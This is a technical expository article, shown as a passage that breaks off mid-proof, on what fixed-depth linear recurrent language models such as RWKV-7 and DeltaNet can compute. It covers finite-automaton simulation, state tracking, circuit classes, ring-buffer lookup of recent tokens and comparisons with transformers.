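# What fixed-depth recurrent language models can compute: lookup over recent tokens, state tracking and the comparison with transformers

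## Recurrent language models and how their computing power is measured

A recurrent language model is a neural network that processes text one piece at a time and stores what it retains of the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that instead stores a record of every earlier piece and consults it at each step. Recurrent networks are older, but the classic versions had to process text strictly in order, which made them slow to train, and transformers displaced them. A newer family, the linear recurrent networks, largely avoids this slow training and includes Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7. Developers have begun to combine linear recurrent layers with transformer layers in large models such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear.

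A recurrent language model has a fixed memory and a fixed number of layers, so theorists ask what it can compute about a text of any length. Finishing a stock phrase requires only the last few words, but reporting the value of a variable at line 500 of a program requires a running record, because any earlier line may have changed it. Theorists compare architectures by proving which tasks of this sort each one can perform, usually using finite automata and Boolean circuits as benchmarks. For instance, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that four layers of RWKV-7 are enough to recognise any regular language, which amounts to running any finite automaton.

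### Inside a layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A fixed-depth model has the same number of layers however long the text is. For example, the largest RWKV-7 model that Peng and colleagues released has 32 layers, vectors of 2,560 numbers and 2.9 billion parameters.

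Each layer has two parts. One mixes information between positions in the text, using attention in a transformer and recurrence in a recurrent model. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. RWKV-7 also blends in some of the preceding token's vector before these steps, and squares the positive results. Proofs about these models rely heavily on the fact that a wide enough MLP can reproduce any table that assigns an output to each of finitely many possible inputs.

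Both parts add their output to the vector without overwriting what is there, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A proof can reserve separate coordinates of this vector for each layer, so that deeper layers can read everything the earlier ones wrote. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each part runs. This could erase information stored in the size of the numbers, so Peng and colleagues use one-hot codes, which are lists of zeros with a single 1. These codes all have the same Euclidean length, so rescaling them loses no information.

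After the last layer, an ordinary language model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Theorists usually want the model to accept or reject a string instead. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common convention for this. The model reads the string with a special start symbol in front, and it accepts the string if a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the last token's vector is positive.

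### A growing cache and a fixed state

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of the earlier tokens and returns an average of their values, weighted towards the best matches. It therefore has to keep those keys and values in a key-value cache, and both the size of the cache and the time per token grow with every token.

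A recurrent layer keeps a matrix, called the state, for each of its heads (parallel copies of the same mechanism, each with its own weights) and updates it at every token. In the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7, each layer has 40 heads with a 64 × 64 state, so it stores 163,840 numbers however many tokens it has read. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory used by attention and recurrent layers in a model of about seven billion parameters that stores 16-bit numbers. At 32,000 tokens of context, an ordinary attention layer holds 512 MiB. Letting heads share keys and values reduces this to 128 MiB, and then limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 MiB. The model's recurrent layer holds 1.05 MiB.

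### The linear recurrence

One formula covers nearly all the recurrent layers in this field. With every vector written as a row,

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + v_t^{\top}k_t .$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, and the state starts at zero. The transition matrix $A_t$ acts on the previous state. The product $v_t^{\top}k_t$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the $i$th number of the value $v_t$ times the $j$th number of the key $k_t$. Adding this matrix to the state stores the value under that key. To read the state, the layer forms a query $r_t$, which the RWKV papers call the receptance, and computes $r_tS_t^{\top}$. If the state holds a single pair, $v^{\top}k$, the result is $(r_tk^{\top})\,v$, the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key.

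The layer computes $A_t$, $v_t$, $k_t$ and $r_t$ from its input at token $t$ and never from the state. That is what makes the recurrence linear, and it is also why such layers train quickly. Unrolled, the formula becomes

$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i^{\top}k_i\,A_{i+1}A_{i+2}\cdots A_t ,$$

which contains nothing but sums and products of matrices already in hand. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a processor can multiply neighbouring pairs all at once, then pairs of pairs, and finish a product of $n$ matrices in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The older networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at each step, for example by setting its negative entries to zero, and the regrouping fails.

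Architectures differ mainly in the transition matrices they allow.

| Layer | Transition matrix $A_t$ | What happens to the old state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $I$ | Nothing; new pairs pile up on top |
| Gated (diagonal) recurrence, e.g. RWKV-6 | $\mathrm{diag}(w_t)$, entries between 0 and 1 | Each column fades at its own rate |
| DeltaNet | $I-a_t\,k_t^{\top}k_t$ | A share $a_t$ of the value under key $k_t$ goes |
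| RWKV-7 | $\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-\hat\kappa_t^{\top}(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)$ | Columns fade, and content under a separate removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ goes |

In the first row, $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In the last row, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $a_t$ is a vector, so the strength of removal can vary from column to column.

DeltaNet uses the delta rule. If the key has length 1 and DeltaNet scales the new value by the same $a_t$, looking up the key afterwards returns $(1-a_t)$ times the old value plus $a_t$ times the new one. At $a_t=1$ the new value replaces the old exactly, and values under keys at right angles to this one don't change. Plain linear attention would return the sum of the old and new values. Gating can only fade whole columns, so it can't clear one key without affecting the others unless the keys line up with the columns. Gated DeltaNet,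 the version in Olmo Hybrid, multiplies DeltaNet's matrix by one overall fading factor.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues classify DeltaNet and RWKV-7 as diagonal-plus-low-rank models because their transition matrices are each a diagonal matrix plus a correction built from a single pair of vectors. How much a layer can keep track of depends heavily on which transition matrices it can form.

### Finite automata as products of matrices

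A finite automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. For each token $\sigma$, it has a rule that maps every state to a next state. The automaton processes a string from left to right, applying each token's rule in turn, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language here is any set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

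The smallest interesting example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It needs only two states, *even* and *odd*. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, a 1 flips it, and *odd* is the accepting state.

The automaton also has a form in which its kinship with the linear recurrence is plain. Write the current state as a one-hot row vector, and let $M_\sigma$ be the 0/1 matrix whose row $i$ has its single 1 in the column of the state that follows $i$ when the token is $\sigma$. Multiplying the row vector by $M_\sigma$ then carries out one step. With $\alpha$ for the start state and $\omega$ for a vector that has a 1 at each accepting state, the number

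$$\alpha\,M_{\sigma_1}M_{\sigma_2}\cdots M_{\sigma_n}\,\omega^{\top}$$

is 1 if the automaton accepts the string $\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_n$ and 0 if it does not. For parity,

$$\alpha=(1,0),\qquad M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \omega=(0,1).$$

On the string 1101 the row vector goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, back to $(1,0)$, stays there for the 0, and ends at $(0,1)$. The product with $\omega^{\top}$ is 1, as it should be for three 1s. (Peng and colleagues put the single 1 in each column of the matrix, a convention under which the same product runs through the string from its last token. Reversing all the strings of a regular language gives another regular language, so the class of languages covered does not change.)

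The linear recurrence computes this product if $A_t=M_{\sigma_t}$ and the layer writes the start vector at the beginning and nothing after that. A layer that could use any 0/1 matrix as its transition could therefore run any automaton on its own. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 layers can't use every such matrix, because their transitions make only one correction to a diagonal matrix per token, and an automaton's matrix may differ from a diagonal one in many rows.

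### State tracking

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a state-tracking problem as one where the text gives a sequence of updates to the world and the task is to report the world's final state. If the world has finitely many possible states, this is the same as running a finite automaton.

The standard hard case is a shell game. Five objects sit in positions 1 to 5, and each token swaps the objects in two positions. Suppose the text swaps 1 with 3, then 3 with 5, then 4 with 2. The object that began in position 5 ends in position 3. If the first two swaps are reversed, it ends in position 1. The order of the tokens therefore matters, unlike in parity, where shuffling the string doesn't change the answer. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so an automaton with 120 states solves the task. Peng and colleagues turn it into a yes-or-no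 question by asking whether all five objects end where they started.

Mathematicians call this the word problem of $S_5$, the group of all permutations of five objects. The problem is to find the product of a given list of permutations. Parity is the same problem for $S_2$, the group of permutations of two objects, and *M$^2$RNN* (2026) uses this equivalence to place parity among the simple cases. The five-object problem also appears in more familiar tasks. A line of Python that exchanges two entries of a list and a sentence in which Alice and Carl trade coins both describe swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also showed how to encode any sequence of permutations of five pieces as a sequence of chess moves, provided the notation records only each move's starting and ending squares.

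### Circuit classes

Theorists measure how hard such a task is by how deep a circuit it needs. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task on strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. In the four circuit classes below, circuit size may grow only polynomially in $n$, and a single simple procedure must construct all the circuits in a family, a condition called uniformity. The last two classes concern ordinary step-by-step computers.

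| Class | Definition | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, any number of inputs per gate | Whether two 1s stand side by side |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Parity |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to $\log n$; gates with at most two inputs | Following swaps of five objects |
| PNC1 | Depth proportional to $\log n$; gates that add, subtract and multiply numbers; the answer is yes if the output is positive | The sign of an entry in a long product of integer matrices |
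| L | Memory proportional to $\log n$ | Whether two points of a network are connected |
| P | Time polynomial in $n$ | Computing the reward in a Markov decision process |

Parity shows how the first three differ. Majority gates can be used to test for "at least $k$ ones". An AND of the test for $k$ and the negated test for $k+1$ then tests for "exactly $k$ ones", and an OR of these exact tests over all odd $k$ gives the parity, at a depth that does not depend on $n$. With two-input gates, the natural method is a tree that combines neighbouring bits, then neighbouring results, for about $\log_2 n$ levels. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, because constant-depth circuits without majority gates need exponential size for it.

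The tree also explains why every regular language is in NC1. Its leaves hold the automaton's matrices, and each node above them multiplies the two matrices below it. The matrices have a fixed size and contain only 0s and 1s, so a small circuit of fixed depth can do each multiplication. If the entries can be integers of any size, the same tree gives a PNC1 computation, using arithmetic gates and a test of the result's sign. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues calculate that for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is roughly 256 to 400. At those lengths, a Boolean circuit for a PNC1 problem needs only about three times the depth of an NC1 circuit, so they regard both classes as practical to parallelise.

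The known relations are

$$\mathsf{AC}^0\subsetneq\mathsf{TC}^0\subseteq\mathsf{NC}^1\subseteq\mathsf{PNC}^1\subseteq\mathsf{L}\subseteq\mathsf{P}.$$

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Researchers have exponential lower bounds for AC0 and other restricted classes, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). They have very little for TC0. Nobody has strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), and nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still had to assume it.

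A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that a very simple translation turns any instance of the other problem into an instance of this one. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of $S_5$ is complete for NC1, with translations that AC0 circuits can perform. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates the theorem in its general form, which covers every finite nonsolvable group, roughly one that does not break down into commutative pieces. Five is the smallest number of objects whose permutations form a nonsolvable group. The permutations of four objects form a solvable group, and its word problem is in TC0. If constant-depth majority circuits could track five objects through any sequence of swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, and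 TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

### What it means that an architecture can compute something

A model is an architecture with particular numbers filled in as its weights. An architecture can compute $f$ if some number of layers and some setting of the weights give a model that answers correctly on every input of every length. The weights are chosen before the input, so the same weights must work for all lengths. The number of layers, the width of the vectors and the number of heads may depend on $f$, and a more complicated automaton may well need a wider model, but none of them may grow with the length of the input.

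Removing the limit on depth can reverse a result about what a model can compute. Gu and colleagues argued in 2021 that linear state-space models, a branch of the linear recurrent family, can simulate general recurrent networks, which can follow permutations. Merrill and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that, with a fixed number of layers, the main models of that branch stay within TC0, so they cannot follow permutations if TC0 and NC1 differ. The two results are compatible because the earlier argument allowed an unlimited number of layers.

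A claim that an architecture *cannot* compute $f$ rules out every setting of the weights, including any that training might find. But it concerns inputs of unbounded length. If inputs are limited to 1,000 tokens, for example, there are finitely many of them, and a large enough model could store all the answers. A claim that an architecture can compute $f$ means only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

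### Precision

Neither kind of claim is complete until it says how many bits the model has for each number. Three conventions are common.

Under fixed precision the number of bits is constant, as it is in real models; Peng and colleagues, for example, trained theirs in a 16-bit format. A recurrent model with fixed precision has finitely many possible memory contents, so it is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages. The most such a model could do is recognise all of them. Fixed precision restricts transformers more. Merrill and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a fixed-precision transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text, because each of the $n$ tokens would get a share of $1/n$, which eventually becomes too small for the format to represent.

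Logarithmic precision allows a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, which is enough to store a position in the text or a count of tokens. This assumption is fairly realistic, since $\log_2 n$ is only 16 for $n = 65{,}536$ tokens. Polynomial precision allows $n^c$ bits for some constant $c$. Exact arithmetic on a product of $n$ integer matrices needs polynomial precision because the entries can have a number of digits proportional to $n$. The choice of precision can change an architecture's complexity class. Merrill and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper on parallelism that the older, nonlinear recurrent networks can solve L-complete problems with logarithmic precision and P-complete problems with polynomial precision.

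The rounding rule can change what a model can compute. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025, assuming exact arithmetic, that a linear recurrence cannot compute parity if its transition matrices have no negative eigenvalues, which means roughly that they may shrink a direction in the state but never flip it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a DeltaNet-type model that obeys the same restriction but still tells strings of even length from strings of odd length, which is the same as computing parity when every symbol is 1. The model stores each number as a multiple of 1/25, and the rounding produces the alternation between even and odd, which exact multiplication could not do.

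## Looking up the last few tokens

The easiest way to handle a text of any length is to make the output at each token depend only on the last $m$ tokens. There are then finitely many cases, and a table can list the right output for each. The four-layer proof for RWKV-7 uses its third layer for such a table, except that the output may also depend on the position in the text modulo $m$.

Let $\sigma_t$ be the token at position $t$, and let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of different tokens in the alphabet $\Sigma$. The table is

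$$\Xi[\,t \bmod m,\ \sigma_t,\ \sigma_{t-1},\ \dots,\ \sigma_{t-m+1}\,].$$

There are $m$ possible remainders and $|\Sigma|^m$ possible windows, so the table has $m|\Sigma|^m$ entries. At the first $m-1$ positions, the window starts before the text does, and a padding symbol fills the empty places.

An n-gram language model is a table of this kind. It predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, and it was a standard tool for predicting words before neural networks. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with $n=4$. After "and was too", the words "upset", "angry", "elated" and "excited" each have probability 1/4, and after "go back to", "sleep" and "bed" each have probability 1/2. In terms of $\Xi$, the window length is $m=n-1$, the position makes no difference, and each entry is a list of probabilities for the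 next token. RWKV-7 has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a complete table for $n=3$ would need about 4.3 billion rows, one for each window.

### A ring buffer in the state

Peng and colleagues prove (Lemma 7 of their appendix) that one RWKV-7 layer can reproduce any table $\Xi$ if its input includes the position modulo $m$, which two earlier layers can supply. The recurrent part of the layer stores the last $m$ tokens, and the MLP looks up the answer.

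The storage works as a ring buffer, a row of $m$ slots that the layer fills in order before starting again at the first, so that each new token replaces the oldest one. The slots are columns of the state matrix. At position $t$ the layer writes to slot $s = t \bmod m$, or to slot $m$ when the remainder is 0. With $e_i$ for the one-hot row vector that has its 1 in place $i$, the update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - e_s^{\top}e_s) + e_{\sigma_t}^{\top}e_s .$$

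The matrix in brackets is the identity with its $s$th diagonal entry changed to 0, so multiplying by it clears column $s$ and leaves the other columns unchanged. The second term writes the one-hot code of the new token into the cleared column. This is the delta rule with write strength 1, where the slot number is the key and the token is the value.

Take the alphabet $\{a,b\}$, $m=4$ and the input $a\,b\,b\,a\,b$. After four tokens the slots hold $a$, $b$, $b$ and $a$. The fifth token belongs in slot 1, because 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Writing the row for $a$ above the row for $b$ and leaving out unused rows, the state changes like this:

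$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first arrow erases the old $a$ from slot 1, and the second writes the new $b$. From newest to oldest, the tokens are now in slots 1, 4, 3 and 2, and the window read in that order is $b\,a\,b\,b$.

The slots alone don't determine the window. With the same letters in the same slots at a position with remainder 2, slot 2 would hold the newest token and the window would be $b\,b\,a\,b$. The layer therefore needs the position even for an n-gram model, whose output depends only on the window.

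### How many heads the readout needs

A head applies one query per token. The query $e_j$ returns only column $j$ of the state, which is the token in slot $j$. Reading the whole buffer this way therefore takes $m$ heads, each with its own copy of the state.

The published proof has a small error in the number of heads. Peng and colleagues use a buffer with $2|Q|$ slots, twice the number of states in the automaton, but they provide only $|Q|$ heads and state that these read out the full state. With one slot per head, half the buffer would go unread. Merrill and colleagues rebuild the same buffer in DeltaNet with one head per slot, which is the right number. Half as many heads would be enough only if each returned two slots at once, for example with the query $e_j + 2e_{j+|Q|}$, and the lemma doesn't use such queries. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because doubling the number of heads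 adds no layers and the number of heads still doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The formula above also needs the fading factors and removal strengths to equal 1, which a real RWKV-7 layer can only approach. The layer computes fading factors strictly between about 0.545 and 1, and removal strengths strictly between 0 and 1. It would therefore leave a faint trace of the old token in its slot and slightly weaken the other slots. The traces can be made as small as necessary, so an MLP can filter them out if its thresholds have some margin.

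### The table as an MLP

The MLP receives $m+1$ one-hot codes, one for the position and one for the contents of each slot. It has one hidden unit for every key of the table. Let $p_s$ be the entry of the position code for remainder $s$, and let $u_{j,c}$ be the entry for token $c$ in the code from slot $j$. The unit for the key with remainder $s$ and slot contents $c_1,\dots,c_m$ computes

$$h=\max\Big(0,\ \ p_s+\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{j,c_j}-m\Big).$$

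If all $m+1$ codes match the key, the entries sum to $m+1$ and $h=1$. If any code doesn't match, the sum is at most $m$ and $h=0$. Exactly one unit is therefore active at each token, and the MLP's second matrix maps it to the corresponding table entry. RWKV-7's MLP also squares $h$, which has no effect because $h$ is 0 or 1. The layer doesn't need a separate constant for the $-m$. The position code always contains exactly one 1, so subtracting $m$ from the weight of each of its entries has the same effect.

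In the example, the active unit at $t=5$ adds up "remainder 1", "$b$ in slot 1", "$b$ in slot 2", "$b$ in slot 3" and "$a$ in slot 4", and gets $5-4=1$. The unit for the same slot contents at remainder 2 gets $4-4=0$. The table has $4\times 2^4=64$ entries, so it takes 64 hidden units. Padding adds 14 more units for the 2, 4 and 8 possible beginnings at the first three positions, for a total of 78. A slot that the layer has not yet written reads as all zeros, so the extra units check that a slot is empty by subtracting anything in it.

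A longer window needs little extra memory but a much larger table. Each additional token adds one column to the state and one head to read it, while the number of hidden units grows by a factor of slightly more than $|\Sigma|$. A one-hot code for 65,536 tokens would not fit in the 64 rows of an RWKV-7 state, but a 16-bit binary code and its complement would take only 32. A layer of the 2.9-billion-parameter model has 40 heads, so it could hold and read out the last 40 tokens. However, no MLP could have a hidden unit for each of the $65{,}536^{40}$ possible windows. Even for an alphabet of three symbols and a window of 18 tokens, which Merrill and colleagues use in a construction for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices, the table has about 7 billion entries.

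### Other recurrent layers

Plain linear attention can't maintain this buffer, because it never empties a slot. Suppose there are again four slots and the inputs are $a\,b\,b\,a\,b\,b$ and $b\,b\,b\,a\,a\,b$. In both cases slot 1 has received one $a$ and one $b$, slot 2 two $b$s, slot 3 one $b$ and slot 4 one $a$. The state and the current token are the same in both cases, but the fifth token was $b$ in the first input and $a$ in the second, so no later computation on this state can recover the fifth token. Under plain linear attention, the buffer works only while the text has no more tokens than the state has slots.

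A layer can do without the delta rule if it can empty a slot another way. When the key is one-hot, the matrix $I-e_s^{\top}e_s$ is diagonal, so a gated recurrence with a separate fading factor for each column can use the same matrix. The factor must be 0 for column $s$ and 1 for the rest, so the layer needs the position as an input to select the column. If a head has a single fading factor for its whole state, as in Mamba-2, the layer can keep each slot in its own head and empty one head at a time. RWKV-7's own gate can't erase a slot in one step, because it always keeps at least 54.5% of the contents. It could still fade a slot to about 0.2% of its old value over ten steps, but the layer would need some spare slots.

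A recurrence with a fixed transition matrix can keep a window of recent tokens without a position counter. Nandakumar and colleagues study state-space models whose state is a vector with the update $h_t = Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$, where $x_t$ represents the current token and $A$ never changes. The token $i$ steps back contributes $A^iBx_{t-i}$ to the current state, so if $A^m=0$, the state depends only on the last $m$ tokens. If the eigenvalues of $A$ are small but nonzero, older tokens fade quickly. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, for example, a token five steps back has a weight of 0.00001 along the corresponding eigenvector. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that such a model can match any n-gram model's probabilities as closely as desired, using one hidden neuron for each n-gram rule.

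Many recurrent models also have a component that provides a short window directly. RWKV-7 blends each token's vector with the preceding one before each of a layer's two parts. Peng and colleagues call this token shift and describe it as a kind of short convolution, which is a weighted sum over a few neighbouring positions. Mamba and many other models also have a short convolution. Because RWKV-7 shifts twice per layer, token shift alone can carry information up to 64 tokens in a 32-layer model. But depth limits this window, and four layers reach only eight tokens back. The ring buffer suits a fixed-depth proof because a longer window needs more slots and heads but no more layers.

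### Fixed offsets in transformers

A transformer doesn't need a buffer, because its cache already contains every earlier token. It only has to select the right ones. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that it can do so for any n-gram model and gives several constructions. In the simplest, a single layer has $n-1$ heads, and each attends to a different fixed offset, from the current token to the one $n-2$ steps back. If each position has its own unit vector as its key, a head can use the unit vector of the position $j$ steps back as its query, which matches that position's key better than any other. Together, the heads' outputs identify the tokens in the window, and the last part of the network uses them to look up the probabilities in a table.

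The second construction has $n-1$ layers with one head each. Each layer copies information from the preceding position, so the tokens move forward one step per layer, much as they do through a stack of token shifts. A third construction uses a single head in a single layer, but it packs the text into the digits of one number and needs bits in proportion to the text's length. The first two need only logarithmic precision. In all three, the table is as large as it is in RWKV-7. The final vector in the first two has on the order of $|\Sigma|^{n-1}$ entries, one for each window.

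These proofs assume hard attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the best match. The first proof also extends to sparse attention, which can give some tokens zero weight. Ordinary softmax attention gives every token some weight, and *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models? (2024)* suggests that ignoring irrelevant tokens completely could help a model learn such tasks. For texts of bounded length, the difference matters little to what the architecture can represent. If the right token's score exceeds every other score by 20, the other tokens in a million-token text together receive about 0.2% of the weight. For texts of unbounded length, the gap between scores has to keep growing, and Svete and Cotterell only conjecture that softmax transformers can approximate language models whose average text length is finite.

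| Mechanism | Needs the position? | What grows with the window |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule or erasing gate, as a ring buffer | Yes, modulo $m$ | Slots and heads |
| Fixed transition matrix | No | Size of the state |
| Token shift or short convolution | No | Layers, or width of the convolution |
| Attention, one head per offset | Yes | Heads |
| Attention, one head per layer | Yes | Layers |

There is some evidence that trained transformers work with n-grams. Svete and Cotterell cite studies that found attention heads in different layers which jointly identify particular n-grams and base predictions on them. They don't suggest that trained models use the constructions in their proofs, though. There are several different constructions, and an n-gram computation may be spread over heads or over layers, so looking at what individual heads attend to can't show whether a transformer has learned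 one. Nandakumar and colleagues also object that the heads in these proofs use only the positions of tokens and ignore the tokens themselves, which makes the proofs less informative about trained models.

### How small a recurrent memory can be

The ring buffer stores far less than the table contains, and older work on the Elman network shows how large this saving can be. The Elman network is a classic nonlinear recurrent network whose memory is a single vector. At each token, it multiplies this vector by a matrix, adds a term for the new token and applies a simple function to each entry, or neuron. If this is a step function, every neuron is 0 or 1.

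*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) shows that such a network can store an n-gram model's window in $(n-1)\lceil\log_2(|\Sigma|+1)\rceil$ neurons, with a binary code for each of the last $n-1$ tokens. When a new token arrives, the network shifts every code down one slot, drops the oldest and puts the new one in the first slot. The network doesn't need to know the token's position to do this. An RWKV-7 layer can't make this shift in one step, because the shift changes every slot at once and the layer can make only one correction to a diagonal matrix per token. Instead, RWKV-7 leaves the stored tokens where they are and changes which slot it writes to.

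An automaton for the same n-gram model needs a state for every window, so $|\Sigma|^{n-1}$ states. With two letters and $n=11$, that is 1,024 states, against 20 neurons for the network. Not every automaton can be compressed this much, even though $D$ binary neurons have $2^D$ configurations. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling (2023)* goes through the relevant constructions. Marvin Minsky's, from 1954, takes on the order of $|\Sigma||Q|$ neurons for an automaton with $|Q|$ states. In 1995, Piotr Indyk reduced this to $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$ and proved that some automata need at least about $\sqrt{|Q|}$ neurons. The network has to carry out the automaton's transitions as well as record its state, and an arbitrary set of transitions has no pattern to exploit. The n-gram model needs few neurons because its transitions are very regular, each moving every token down one place.

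A second limit comes from the next-token probabilities the network has to produce. In these networks the scores for the next token are a fixed linear function of the hidden vector. If the scores are arranged in a matrix with one row for each state of the automaton and one column for each possible next token, the matrix's rank is at most about $D$, the number of entries in the hidden vector. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, give a lower bound on the order of $|Q||\Sigma|$ neurons for arbitrary language models based on deterministic automata. The rank argument alone can't give a bound that large, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its smaller dimension. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models (2024)* accordingly uses the smaller of the number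 of states and the number of tokens when it extends the bottleneck to a wider class of models. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model? (2024)* gives a bound that grows with $|Q|$ for automata whose matrix has rank $|Q|$.

Producing an n-gram model's probabilities can take far more neurons than storing the window. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and $n=3$, Svete and colleagues' formula gives 34 neurons, but only if the scores are a linear function of the bits in the two stored codes. They prove that some n-gram models need a hidden vector with at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary, which is 65,536 here.

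An MLP between the recurrent state and the output removes this limit on the state, which is why the ring buffer can stay small. The bottleneck then applies to the model's final vector, which has 2,560 entries in the largest released RWKV-7. That is too few to reproduce every n-gram model over its vocabulary exactly, even for $n=2$. A transformer with the same final width has the same limitation. This limitation doesn't affect the automaton proof, in which the table returns one of finitely many codes and the model only has to accept or reject.

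### From a window to an instruction

Bounded lookup therefore doesn't separate recurrent models from transformers. It is also easy in circuit complexity terms, since it is in AC0. A circuit for inputs of a given length has the positions built in, so it needs only one AND gate for each key and an OR gate to combine the keys that share an answer. But no table with a fixed window can compute parity, because changing one token just before the window reverses the correct answer and leaves the key the same.

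In the four-layer proof, the table's output at each token mostly specifies the vectors from which the fourth layer builds its next transition matrix. The fourth layer's state carries information from as far back as the first token, and the lookup lets the layer choose each update based on the last $m$ tokens, whereas a single layer could use only the current token and its neighbour. Merrill and colleagues call the first three layers a router, and reuse it for tasks harder than running a finite automaton by changing only the window length and the table's outputs.

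## Keeping count of position inside a recurrence

The ring buffer needs the position in the text modulo $m$, which a recurrent layer has to compute itself. Attention returns a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so transformer designers usually add a code for the position to each token's vector or build the position into the match between queries and keys. A linear recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and applies the same functions to its input at every token, usually with no code for the position. Peng and colleagues describe RWKV-7's fading factors as an implicit positional encoding, but fading shows only roughly how old an entry is, and the buffer needs an exact remainder.

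The obvious method is to add 1 to an entry of the state at every token and take the remainder later, but the count then grows without limit. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, point out that storing the count at position $t$ takes $\log_2(t+1)$ bits, and that a later part of the network must then approximate the remainder function, which is hard to learn because it jumps and repeats. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, add that normalisation makes the remainder of a large count even harder to recover. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, show that state-space models with unbounded precision can count this way and so recognise some non-regular languages.

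The RWKV-7 proof needs the position modulo $2n$, where $n$ is the number of states of the automaton. It tracks this using quantities that repeat, first a sign and then an angle, instead of a count that grows.

### A sign that flips

Lemma 5 of the RWKV-7 paper gives a single layer that reports whether the current token is the first and whether its position is odd or even. Token shift settles the first question, because the first token has no predecessor to blend in. For the second, the layer writes a 1 into the top left corner of the state at the first token and writes nothing afterwards:

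$$S_1=e_1^{\top}e_1,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}\,(I-2e_1^{\top}e_1)\quad\text{for } t\ge 2 .$$

The matrix in brackets is the identity with its first diagonal entry changed to $-1$. The corner entry therefore alternates $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$, and the query $e_1$ reads it. In the delta rule, this is a removal strength of 2, which subtracts twice the stored value and so reverses its sign.

### Two reflections make a rotation

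If $\hat\kappa$ has length 1, the matrix $I-2\hat\kappa^{\top}\hat\kappa$ is a reflection, which reverses the part of a vector along $\hat\kappa$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying the same reflection twice restores the original vector, so a layer that repeats one reflection can only track whether it has applied it an odd or even number of times. Lemma 6 adds a second layer that uses the first layer's odd-or-even signal to alternate between two reflections.

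The second layer also starts with $S_1=e_1^{\top}e_1$ and writes nothing later, so only the first row of its state is ever nonzero, and only the first two entries of that row matter. At even positions it reflects along $\hat\kappa=e_1$. At odd positions from the third on, it reflects along

$$\hat\kappa=\cos(\pi/n)\,e_1+\sin(\pi/n)\,e_2 ,$$

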